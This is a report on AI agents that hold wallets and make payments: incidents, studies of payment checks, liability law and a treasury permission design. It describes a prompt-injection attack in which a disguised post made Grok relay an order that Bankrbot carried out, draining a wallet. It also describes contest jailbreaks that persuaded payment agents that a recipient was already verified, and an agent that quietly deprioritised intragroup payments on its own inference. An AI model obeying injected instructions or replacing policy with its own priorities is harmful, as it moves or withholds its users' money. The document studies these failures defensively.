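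Evidence from trading also favours simple rules. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of language-model agents managing money on two systems. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move, and the study found no measurable difference in decision quality between leading models. A slider setting kept the agents' borrowing at a fixed level relative to their funds, even though price swings varied in size by a factor of 5.7. A two-line rule that set exit prices in advance was the most effective way to close a trade, ahead of every method that left the decision to the agents.

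## Losses from AI agents' wallets and tests of payment checks

In Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent no way to pay for purchases by itself. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can spend on its own unless somebody restricts it, and it can send money to strangers without going through a bank. In February 2026, one of these agents sent a stranger about 52 million tokens when it meant to send about $300 worth. In May, an outsider tricked an AI chatbot into ordering a transfer of about $150,000. In tests published later that year, fixed checks blocked nearly all payments that broke a written rule, but such checks can't establish whether a payment that follows the rules is owed.

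### What it means for an agent to hold a wallet

A blockchain is a shared ledger that records who owns which tokens. Each owner has an address, which works like an account number, and a private key, a long secret number used to sign transfers from that address. A wallet is software that stores the key and uses it to sign transfers. For a simple transfer, the network that runs the ledger checks little more than whether the signature is valid and the address holds enough tokens.

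In practice, an agent holds a wallet if it can get transfers signed, either with a key it holds or by instructing a service that signs for it. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects such agents to be tested first in cryptocurrency because software can control an address there without opening an account. At a bank, someone first has to deal with identity checks, permissions and liability.

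The manufacturer's €48,000 payment goes through a second person and a bank before the money moves. With a bare wallet, an agent can decide on a payment, sign it and have it settle within seconds. The company has to build any limits and approvals itself, and it can't count on getting a mistaken transfer back. Citibank knew who had received its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders, but the owner of a blockchain address may be anonymous.

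### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, set up an agent called Lobstar Wilde as an experiment. He gave it a wallet holding about $50,000, an account on the social network X and the ability to trade. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money.

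On 22 February 2026, an X user asked for 4 units of the cryptocurrency Solana, about $320, for a relative's medical treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of the token. Pash at first suspected a prompt injection but found a different cause, and published an account of it under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*:

1. The agent's session crashed because one message contained a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider accepted.
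2. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts it to save important facts before shortening a long conversation. The crash skipped this step, and the agent had never written down how many tokens it held.
3. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but not the size of its holding.
4. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance only afterwards, and assumed that all 52 million tokens came from that purchase.
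5. It sent them all.

At the prices reported that day, $300 would have bought between 35,000 and 63,000 tokens, so the agent sent roughly 800 to 1,500 times the intended number. It could have avoided the error by reading the number of tokens from the purchase record or comparing its balance before and after. A hard limit of $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment regardless of what was in the agent's memory.

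Pash's explanation is more believable because it is detailed and unflattering. But it is one developer's interpretation of his own system, and he had some reason to publicise the story because trades in the token generated fees for the agent's wallet. He says the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day.

### What 52 million tokens were worth

Published values for the lost tokens differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

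| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| What the stranger asked for | About $320 |
| What the agent meant to send | About $300 |
| Paper value of the tokens it sent | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| What the recipient reportedly got for them | $40,000 to $50,000 |

The lower figure in each of the last two rows is from DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*. Pash gives the highest paper value. COIN360 puts the paper value at $441,780 and is the source for the $50,000 in proceeds.

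Paper value is the market price multiplied by the number of tokens. It is a poor guide to what a large holder could get by selling, because a large sale in a thinly traded market makes the price collapse, as Molly White explains in her newsletter article on the Trump family's tokens.

Suppose a token trades through a pool that holds 10 million tokens and $50,000. The price for a small trade is about half a cent per token, so 50 million tokens have a paper value of $250,000, but a seller can't get more than the $50,000 in the pool. Many pools set prices by keeping the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars constant. Under that rule, selling 50 million tokens to this pool leaves it with 60 million tokens and $8,333, so the seller receives $41,667.

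Lobstar Wilde's owner couldn't have sold the tokens for their paper value either, so he could probably have raised closer to $50,000 than $450,000 from them. A company with such tokens might use paper value to set limits on outgoing transfers, since it is the more cautious measure, but the treasurer should count only the likely sale proceeds as available cash.

### The transfer from Grok's wallet

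People on X can address Grok, xAI's chatbot, in public posts. Another company, Bankr, runs Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency orders posted on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. In a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr said that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet".

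The attacker first sent the wallet a free membership token, which switched on Bankr's full transfer functions, and then posted a disguised instruction. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which reconstructed the sequence from posts on X, Grok decoded the instruction in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, a transfer it reported on 4 May. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, again a paper value.

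An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok so that one AI system couldn't pass harmful orders to another, but this safeguard disappeared when developers rewrote the software. Bankr has since restored it in a stricter form and added optional controls, including a setting that disables actions triggered by replies on X.

The system had two other weaknesses besides the missing safeguard. An outsider could widen the wallet's permissions by sending it a gift, which is like letting a supplier raise its own payment limit. Bankrbot also treated any post from Grok's account as authorisation, although Grok replies publicly to almost anyone who asks. Checking the sender's identity could not have stopped the order, because it did come from Grok's account.

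BeInCrypto reports that the attacker's side quickly sold the tokens and that about 80% of the money was later returned. A group from the token's community disputed Bankr's account. It said the attacker had offered to return the money only after community members found out his personal details, and the remaining 20% was still in dispute. Bankr's statement is the best evidence on how its software worked, but the company had an interest in presenting the incident as Grok's mistake.

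A hard limit on each transfer would have stopped this payment too. An allowlist of recipients would have worked for Grok's wallet but not for Lobstar Wilde, which regularly paid strangers.

### A check between the request and the payment

Neither wallet seems to have had an effective payment check, a program that inspects an agent's request before anything carries it out. A typical check works like this:

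1. The agent asks a payment tool to send an amount to a recipient.
2. The check reads the recipient and amount from the request itself and ignores the conversation that led to it.
3. It compares them with a policy that the agent can't edit.
4. If the request fits the policy, the tool makes the payment. Otherwise no money moves, and the agent gets a refusal.

Such a check is a hard block for software and is deterministic, meaning the same request, policy and running total always produce the same answer.

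*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a payment check against attacks that people had written to win prize money. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and also designed, ran and analysed the study. The attacks came from a public contest that, from March 2026, offered $6,500 in prizes for getting a simulated bank's payment agent to break its policy. The contest produced 4,371 usable attempts in 1,128 sessions. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest level.

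Uchibeke then replayed the attempts on 14 models from eight developers, with and without the check. Uchibeke tried each attempt both with the contestant's last message alone and with the full series of messages. Nearly 226,000 runs finished.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Runs in which the model alone requested a payment | Runs with a forbidden payment, model alone | Runs with a forbidden payment, with the check |
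|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000, to anyone | 10.9% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2 | Up to $2,500, to three recipients | 3.0% | 113 to 115 | 0 |
| 3 | Up to $500, to one recipient, with a daily cap | 0.1% | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Up to $1,000, to one recipient, with caps and an audit code | 79.4% | 25 | 0 |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% | 5,362 | 0 |

At Levels 2 to 4, a forbidden payment is one to a recipient outside the policy. The paper reports 140 of these in 76,842 runs, or about one in 550. With the check, there were none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment. Two rows show a range because the paper doesn't fully break down the 140.

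At Level 5, the model was instructed to use the payment tool and told that a guard would stop the payment. Without the check, there was no guard. The large figure at this level therefore doesn't show that attackers easily fooled the models.

Level 4 is more relevant to a treasury. Models requested payments in four out of five Level 4 runs because their instructions authorised documented transfers to one approved recipient. The check let nearly all of these through, although every request resulted from an attempt to manipulate the agent, because it could not verify whether a payment had a genuine purpose. If a fraudster persuades the manufacturer's agent to pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived, this kind of check will allow the payment as long as it is within the limits.

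The test's design largely explains the zeros. Uchibeke describes the Level 5 result as structural, because a policy that allows no payments must refuse every one. Much the same is true at Levels 2 to 4, where the study counts payments to recipients outside the list and the check refuses exactly those. The result mainly confirms that the software worked and that nobody found a way around it. With no failures in 790 contest sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.38% per session, at 95% confidence.

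All 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the study's 790 sessions, including 67 from a single session. Most resulted from one technique, which led the model to treat the recipient as already verified by the bank. The technique worked on seven of the 14 models. It didn't affect the check, because the check looked up the actual recipient instead of relying on the conversation.

Five models never paid a forbidden recipient at Levels 2 to 4, but this is weak evidence that a company using one of them could do without the check. No single attack worked on more than five models, so a model's resistance to one attack is little evidence that it would resist another. The contestants were also competing for modest prizes, and someone trying to steal a company's cash would have reason to try harder.

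The study didn't measure false refusals. It included no ordinary customers with legitimate requests. The check allowed 99.3% of requests, but Uchibeke warns against treating that figure as a measure of accuracy. A company would need to run the check on its own past payments to find out how many legitimate ones the check would block. Uchibeke released the data and analysis code, so others can recompute the main results, which partly offsets the conflict of interest.

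### Payment mandates and the three bounds

A check also needs a reliable record of what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, provides this through payment mandates, which are recorded, often digitally signed, statements of what an agent may buy or pay on someone's behalf. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized*, describe three mandates for a purchase. At the manufacturer, they might work like this:

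1. The treasurer approves an *open mandate*, which lets the agent spend up to $50,000 on packaging from any of three suppliers by Friday.
2. The agent chooses a supplier, and a *checkout mandate* fixes the contents of the order at $48,000.
3. The agent's key signs a *closed payment mandate* for that purchase.

If the company pays in cryptocurrency, its wallet must then sign a separate permission for the transfer. The mandate specifies a merchant and an amount in ordinary money, while the permission specifies a blockchain address and a number of tokens. In AP2's sample code for one payment method, the address and number come from the seller's payment request. Unless a program compares the two, the wallet can therefore sign a transfer that doesn't match the mandate, even when the mandate is correct.

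In November 2026, You and colleagues proved that such a permission must limit who can receive the money, the total amount and when transfers can happen in order to stay within a mandate that has a fixed set of payees, a spending cap and an end date. The proof assumes that an attacker gets hold of the permission. If any of these limits is missing, the attacker can make a transfer that the mandate forbids.

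The table shows what could happen if the treasurer's mandate allows one payment of 48,000 USDC to the packaging supplier by Friday. (USDC is a token designed to be worth one dollar.)

| Missing bound | What the signed permission allows | What goes wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The supplier can send 48,000 USDC to any address by Friday | A thief steals the supplier's key and takes the money | $48,000 |
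| Total amount | The supplier can collect 48,000 USDC a day from Monday to Friday | The supplier collects five times | $192,000 |
| Execution time | The supplier can collect 48,000 USDC once, at any time | The company pays by bank transfer instead, and the supplier uses the old permission months later | $48,000 |

A missing limit can be hard to spot because the screen may show all the right details. In an example from You and colleagues, a wallet's permission for a $25 coffee subscription shows the right shop, the right amount and a deadline of Friday. But the deadline applies only to registering the permission on the blockchain. Once registered, the permission never expires, and whoever controls the shop's key can send the $25 to any address. When the researchers tested a similar permission for 285.09 USDC, they moved the full amount to another address 30 days after the mandate had expired.

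The researchers generated 2,130 permissions, of which 1,680 could break their mandates. Of these 1,680, 265 passed both a check of the displayed details, including the expiry date, and a check against a list of approved addresses. Simulating the intended payment missed half of the 1,680, because the simulation showed only what an honest user would do. The researchers' checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450.

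The same team wrote the checker and most of the tests. It generated the permissions instead of collecting them from real wallets, so the results don't show how often agents sign unsafe permissions in practice. The proof also treats a permission as unsafe if the supplier can forward the money directly to somebody else, which a company that trusts the supplier might not mind. The research doesn't cover card payments, though a treasurer could ask about the same three bounds when granting any standing permission.

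### Checking the effects of a transaction

Even if a permission includes every bound, an agent exchanging one asset for another might send the right amount to the right trading venue and get far too little back. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested a check that looks at a transaction's effects on the wallet instead of only its instructions.

The check first runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and measures how the wallet's balances would change. It then uses a program that proves logical statements to confirm that the result would meet the company's policy, even if prices differ slightly from the estimate. Finally, it attaches conditions to the real transaction, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive. If the result fails any condition, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction.

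The attached conditions matter because prices and even a token's rules can change between the check and the trade. In some scenarios, the wallet sent the right amount, but the supplier received only 10% to 70% of it because of a hidden fee. A condition on the amount received detected the shortfall. This condition is somewhat like the payment-versus-payment arrangement that could have protected KfW.

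This was a small study of 260 scripted scenarios.

| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Legitimate scenarios completed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy check, without attached conditions | 57.9% | 97.5% |
| Full check | 93.6% | 97.5% |

In all nine scenarios where the full check failed, the attacker took about 1.8% of each trade, less than the 3% loss the policy allowed, and repeated this 20 to 30 times. A cumulative limit of $5,000 per session kept the losses to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without any check. Because the limit applied per session, an attacker could wait for a new session and start again.

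Unlike the APort study, this one measured false refusals. The full check blocked three of the 120 legitimate transactions, all large trades that would have moved the market price. In a separate test of five longer sessions, the check let through 183 of 200 ordinary transactions. The cumulative limit stopped nine of the other 17 because normal trading fees had gradually used it up.

Ghosh also had a Claude model review some of the transactions. Showing the model a simulation helped it catch one type of fraud but made it worse at catching another. In the second type, the attacker changed the trading software after the check. The model approved this fraud in two of five cases without the simulation and in all five with it. The simulation was accurate when it ran but out of date by the time of the trade.

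Ghosh designed both the check and the scenarios and doesn't present the rates as estimates of real-world performance. An audit of the first draft found a flaw that let hidden fees through, and Ghosh fixed it. The differences between types of attack are therefore more informative than the overall rate of 93.6%.

### Who bears the loss under US law

In the United States, an AI agent can't be liable for a payment because software isn't a legal person. Responsibility has to fall on a user, developer, operator or other legal party, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports. Who is responsible depends mainly on whether the payer is a consumer or a business and on the payment method.

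| Payment | Who usually bears the loss | Main way to shift it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's electronic bank payment | The consumer, if they gave the agent access to the account | Show that they had told the bank to end the agent's access |
| Consumer's credit card payment | The consumer, if the agent had real or apparent authority | Dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, in which case the merchant usually pays |
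| Business payment order, or any wire transfer | The customer, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith | Show that the bank ignored the procedure or a recorded restriction |

The main rule for electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts is Regulation E. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin concludes that a consumer who gives an agent their credentials is responsible even if the agent goes beyond its instructions, and calls this question "largely settled".

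Lande (2026), however, warned in a law firm's article for banks that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under the same regulation. CBA, the trade association for consumer banks, said it is uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents' payments. The exclusion may be hard to apply because it refers to a "person" who received the means of access, and software is not a person. But a court might treat the company that operates the agent as that person.

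**Business payments.** Companies have less protection. Their payment orders fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. New York's version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), can bind a company to an order it never authorised. To hold the company to the order, the bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed the agreed security procedure and any recorded instruction from the company restricting which orders to accept. The procedure must also be commercially reasonable, which depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the company's usual payments.

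If the manufacturer's agent uses valid credentials to send $480,000 instead of $48,000, the company will probably bear the loss. It has a stronger case if it gave the bank a recorded instruction to reject any order above $50,000. If the bank had time to act on that instruction but paid anyway, it couldn't rely on the security procedure to hold the company responsible. The company couldn't make this argument if the limit were only in the agent's prompt or in a policy the bank never saw.

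**Claims against the agent's provider.** The law is much less settled for disputes between the user and the company that supplies the agent. According to Goodwin, the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The hardest disputes will probably concern details that nobody specified. For example, an agent might book a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves too little time to change planes.

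Contracts can limit how much a customer recovers even when its claim succeeds. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a limit, if the manufacturer paid $1,000 a month and lost $432,000, it could recover at most $12,000. Hua and colleagues propose that providers set money aside in advance and pay users automatically when a record of the agent's actions proves that the agent broke a promise. Their system detected a violation in 64% of the test runs that contained one, and in 80% after they changed the agents' software to keep clearer records.

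## A permission design for a treasury agent, tested against the cases

A company will usually bear the loss if its agent misuses valid bank credentials, so it should decide beforehand how much one failure can cost. The design below sets that limit for a hypothetical American distributor with about $100 million in annual revenue. On a typical working day, the distributor pays 40 invoices totaling $300,000, eight of them above $10,000. It buys some of its goods in euros and hedges part of that cost. The figures are illustrative, and a real company would choose its own from its payment history.

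### Six kinds of permission

| Action | Recipient rule | Per-transaction limit | Cumulative limit | Expiry | Approver | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading balances, invoices and forecasts | Results go only to treasury staff | None | None | 90 days | None | The agent tries to open records outside its folders |
| Proposing payments, transfers or hedges | Any | None | 20 proposals waiting at once | Each proposal lapses after 24 hours | Whoever has authority for that amount | The queue is full |
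| Moving cash between own accounts | Five listed accounts | $250,000 | $1 million in any 24 hours | 90 days | None | A balance report is over an hour old, or a regulator has restricted either bank |
| Paying approved suppliers | Allowlist with fixed account numbers | $50,000, and never more than the invoice | $500,000 in any 24 hours | 30 days | None up to $10,000, one treasury employee above that | A second payment for one invoice, or an insolvency notice for any company in the supplier's group |
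| Hedging | Three approved banks, ordinary forward contracts only, payment versus payment | $500,000 | $3 million in open contracts | 30 days | The treasurer, for every trade | The forecast changes by more than 25% |
| Changing recipients or limits | Not allowed | $0 | $0 | Not applicable | Two people, in a system the agent can't enter | Any attempt suspends all the agent's payments |

The agent can't do anything the table leaves out, such as drawing on a credit line, giving a guarantee or opening an account. Transfers between the distributor's own accounts are easier to reverse than supplier payments, so they have higher limits.

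The other controls depend on the ban on changing recipients and limits. If the agent could add a supplier, it could pay a stranger $10,000 without anyone's approval. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that the biggest risk from a finance agent is its authority rather than its false statements, especially if one agent can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments.

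The distributor should enforce these limits in its payment hub and at its bank, and give the agent separate credentials for each kind of action, so that credentials for internal transfers can't be used to pay a supplier. Expiry dates remove forgotten access, like the unused function that Knight Capital left on its servers for nine years.

Overlapping permissions can weaken a limit. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, approves a request if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Under that rule, an old emergency policy with a $2 million daily limit would let the agent exceed its usual $500,000 limit. The distributor should apply the $500,000 limit to the total the agent pays under all its policies.

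### How much a runaway agent can spend

The most that can still leave through supplier payments, from any given moment, is:

**the smaller of (remaining cumulative limit) and (spending rate × time to stop), plus payments already in flight**

Payments in flight are those the agent has sent but the bank hasn't settled. They can still go through after someone stops the agent.

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay the same $10,000 invoice every two seconds, with a new invoice number each time, so the check for duplicates misses it. Nobody has to approve payments of this size. If staff take 20 minutes to notice and stop the agent, it could make 600 payments worth $6 million. The daily limit of $500,000 stops it after 50 payments, or 100 seconds.

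The table shows how the result changes, assuming no payments are in flight at the start.

| Situation | Rate × time to stop | Remaining limit | Most that can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment every 2 seconds, stopped after 20 minutes | $6 million | $500,000 | $500,000 (50 payments) |
| The same, after $300,000 of ordinary payments | $6 million | $200,000 | $200,000 (20 payments) |
| One payment every 2 seconds, stopped automatically after 30 seconds | $150,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 (15 payments) |
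| One payment every 10 minutes, stopped after 3 hours | $180,000 | $500,000 | $180,000 (18 payments) |

A faster human response to a fast fault helps only if it comes within the first 100 seconds. Adding an hourly limit would help more. The distributor normally pays about $37,500 an hour, so a limit of $100,000 an hour would rarely delay normal payments and would stop the fast loop after ten payments. The daily limit would still be needed for slower faults.

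The system also has to count payments in flight against the limit, just as American brokers have to count unfilled orders. Suppose the daily limit is $500,000 and $300,000 has settled. If the system doesn't count another $80,000 in flight, the day's total could reach $580,000.

*APEX* (2026), another payment system for agents, counts a payment toward the day's spending once it has settled or the agent has used its one-time payment token. That total could leave out requests that the system has approved but the agent hasn't yet acted on. AESP prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the money in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the same remaining amount.

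The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Every payment passes through the same counter. If the agent also has a company card or a login to the bank's website, the bound doesn't cover what it spends there.
- The agent can't raise the limit or reset the counter.
- The limit covers any 24 hours. If it reset at midnight, a fault that began at 11:58 p.m. could send out $1 million within about four minutes.
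- No payment can cost more than its amount. This is roughly true of supplier payments, apart from fees and the cost of fixing the mistake, but not of hedges, whose possible loss the distributor has to estimate separately, as CITIC Pacific's contracts showed.

### Why several agents need one total

If the distributor runs three payment agents and gives each a $500,000 limit, they can spend $1.5 million in a day without breaking any rule. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves more generally that agents that check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. For example, if two agents share a budget of 10, each can confirm that spending 6 is within the budget, but together they spend 12.

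The paper gives two solutions. One is a single ledger that checks the total before each payment. The other is to divide the budget into fixed shares, the method the SEC described for brokers whose systems don't share a running total.

The effect grows with the number of agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A warning about rising prices made them all more likely to buy at once. Every order passed its own checks, but unrecoverable spending averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached $12 million, or 48 times the limit. A shared ledger that reserved money before each purchase kept the risk within the limit in all 300 runs.

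Mohammadi also tried stopping all the agents once losses reached the limit. Losses ended only 3% over the limit when information was instant, but reached 2.2 times the limit when it was delayed by as long as the buying rush lasted.

These results come from a simulation whose designer chose how often the agents would act together. But Mohammadi examined records of real models in two public tests and found that agents tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. When several agents met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. A company that runs ten copies of one agent should therefore expect a misleading email to affect most of them.

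A shared total can have its own faults. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that splits an agent's budget when it hands work to another agent, so that they can't both spend the same allowance. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by handing over a negative amount. Sharing can also be unfair. In *Token Budgets* (2026), four agents sharing a five-cent cap on their running costs spent only four cents, but one made 11 of the 23 calls and another made two. At the distributor, one busy agent could use up the whole limit before another had paid an urgent bill.

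### The earlier cases under this design

The table shows how the design would have handled the failures in earlier sections if its limits worked as written. Several of the companies in those cases had made the same assumption about their own limits.

| Case | Rule that would stop the same kind of error | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| KfW paid a Lehman company minutes after the group's bankruptcy | Payment versus payment, or the hold after an insolvency notice | A prepayment to a supplier that fails before any notice appears |
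| CITIC Pacific signed contracts that could cost far more than their notional amounts suggested | Ordinary forwards only, with a limit on total obligations | A forward based on a forecast that is too high |
| Knight Capital's router kept filling orders that were already full | The ban on paying more than the invoice, then the daily limit | Up to $500,000, if each payment seems to have its own invoice |
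| Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders | The $50,000 hard block | A smaller error that the agent and the approver both misunderstand |
| A Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about an oversized basket | A hard limit on the total, which the agent can't dismiss | A batch that is far too large but still under $500,000 |
| Customers talked Anthropic's shopkeeping agent into discounts and credits | No permission to grant them | An approved supplier's inflated price |
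| Two cryptocurrency agents sent large sums to strangers | The allowlist and the per-transaction limit | A payment to an approved supplier that the distributor doesn't owe |

The design works best against large errors, repeated errors and payments to unknown recipients, but does little against a plausible false invoice. Suppose an approved supplier bills the distributor $9,500 a day for goods that never arrive, and an accomplice in the warehouse confirms each delivery. Every payment is below $10,000 and matches an order and a delivery record, so the supplier collects $190,000 over 20 working days.

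A separate limit for each supplier would reduce this. If the supplier normally receives $60,000 a month, a monthly limit of $75,000 would allow at most $15,000 of false invoices on top of its usual business. But the supplier could take that amount every month, so the distributor would also need surprise stock counts or some other check that doesn't depend on the warehouse's records.

Spending limits also can't catch payments that the agent fails to make. In *Agentic Finance*, a guide from the treasury software company Kyriba, Callway and Grevy (2026) describe an unnamed European company whose agent began treating some transfers between group companies as low priority. It had inferred this from past patterns, not from any policy. An internal audit found the change eight weeks later. A daily list of overdue payments, produced without the agent, would probably have exposed it sooner.

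### Whether a second AI model can approve payments

An AI approver could check all 40 invoices in seconds and wouldn't get tired. But an approval the agent can give itself isn't independent, and even a separate model may make many of the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate at which both accept one is:

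*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

The first term is what both models would miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra amount they miss because of shared errors. Suppose the distributor's agent and a second model each accept 5% of false invoices.

| Correlation between their errors | False invoices that both accept, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5 |
| 0.26 (average for models from different families) | About 15 |
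| 0.36 (average for models from the same family) | About 20 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 50 |

The two averages come from tests in which Gorbett and colleagues used 15 openly available models to judge short factual claims. They measured these correlations from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. By this estimate, a second model cuts the number of accepted false invoices from 50 to between 15 and 20, but a treasurer who assumed the models erred independently would expect only two or three. Using a different developer's model helped little, if at all, in the tests. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models' activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

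Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. These questions were unusually ambiguous, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the error rate for invoices could be much lower. The overlap is more relevant, and it was similar in three other sets of questions.

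Better models may share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and that more accurate models agreed more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

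Better models could still be better approvers, even if their errors were more correlated. Suppose each model accepted only 1% of false invoices but the correlation rose to 0.6. Both would then accept about six in 1,000, fewer than any correlated pair in the table. But two independent models would accept only about one-sixtieth as many, so the treasurer's estimate from multiplying the two error rates would be even further off.

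Hedging forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate models would reduce the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. The distributor would learn more by asking its purchasing manager whether the euro orders are still going ahead.

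None of these studies tested models on approving payments, and most of the models they used are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to the distributor. But anyone who wants to count a second model as dual control should have to show that the two models are independent, because the available evidence suggests they aren't.

The distributor can still use a second model safely if the model can hold payments but not release them, and if staff don't become less careful because they expect it to catch everything. The second model should work from the original order and delivery record, since the agent's summary would repeat the agent's mistakes.

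### The cost of tight limits

The strictest version of this design would require a person to approve every payment. That could be less safe as well as slower. Under the design above, a treasury employee reviews about eight supplier payments a day, which takes 24 minutes at three minutes each. If the threshold fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and 35 of the 40 payments needed approval, the reviews would take an hour and three-quarters, and the employee would probably start spending less time on each.

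Reviewers may become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

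The agents' code may also have improved, in which case approving more of it was reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habit as an explanation because the reviewers who became most approving also tended to cut back most on comments. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good, so this pattern doesn't rule out better code.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that people may also approve an agent's actions because they are tired or under pressure to finish, not because they trust it, and recommend stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Poor information makes careless approval more likely. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 incident reports involved approval requests that showed a command without making its effects clear.

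Tight cumulative limits mostly cause delays on unusual days. In Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to the company's risk limit let through all routine purchases before the rush but only 14% of those during it. Afterwards, even ordinary purchases had to wait for the budget to refill. Doubling the budget reduced the delays, but the company then exceeded its risk limit in a third of the runs.

Suppose the distributor has $700,000 of invoices due on the last day of each month, so $200,000 has to wait. If it loses a 2% early-payment discount on that amount, the delay costs $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year. Permanently raising the limit to $700,000 would avoid that cost but add $200,000 to the most a runaway agent could spend in a day. On these figures alone, the increase is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a failure is below 24%, which seems likely for a well-tested system.

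The distributor has better options than a permanent increase. It could raise the limit for one day a month and have the increase expire automatically, which would expose the extra money on about 5% of working days. A treasury employee could also release the remaining payments by hand. In Mohammadi's simulation, allowing a limited number of extra approvals restored 93% of the purchases after the rush and added $75,000 of risk that somebody had knowingly accepted. Payroll and taxes should have their own limit, so that a fault in supplier payments can't delay them.

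So the objection to tight limits is right about approvals but weaker against hard limits. Every approval takes someone's attention, whereas a hard limit set well above ordinary spending takes almost none until something unusual happens. A company should therefore require few approvals and set strict limits on total spending.

### How the design compares with 2026 guidance

Callway and Grevy's guide includes a template close enough to this design to compare line by line. Kyriba sells treasury software with AI agents, as the guide acknowledges, and would benefit if readers decided they needed elaborate approval and logging systems.

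| Action | Callway and Grevy's template | The distributor's design |
|---|---|---|
| Reading balances | No approval | No approval |
| Moving cash within the group | Under $1 million, with two approvals | Up to $250,000 each and $1 million a day, with no approval |
| Suspending a suspicious payment | A person must approve | The agent or a second model may hold it |
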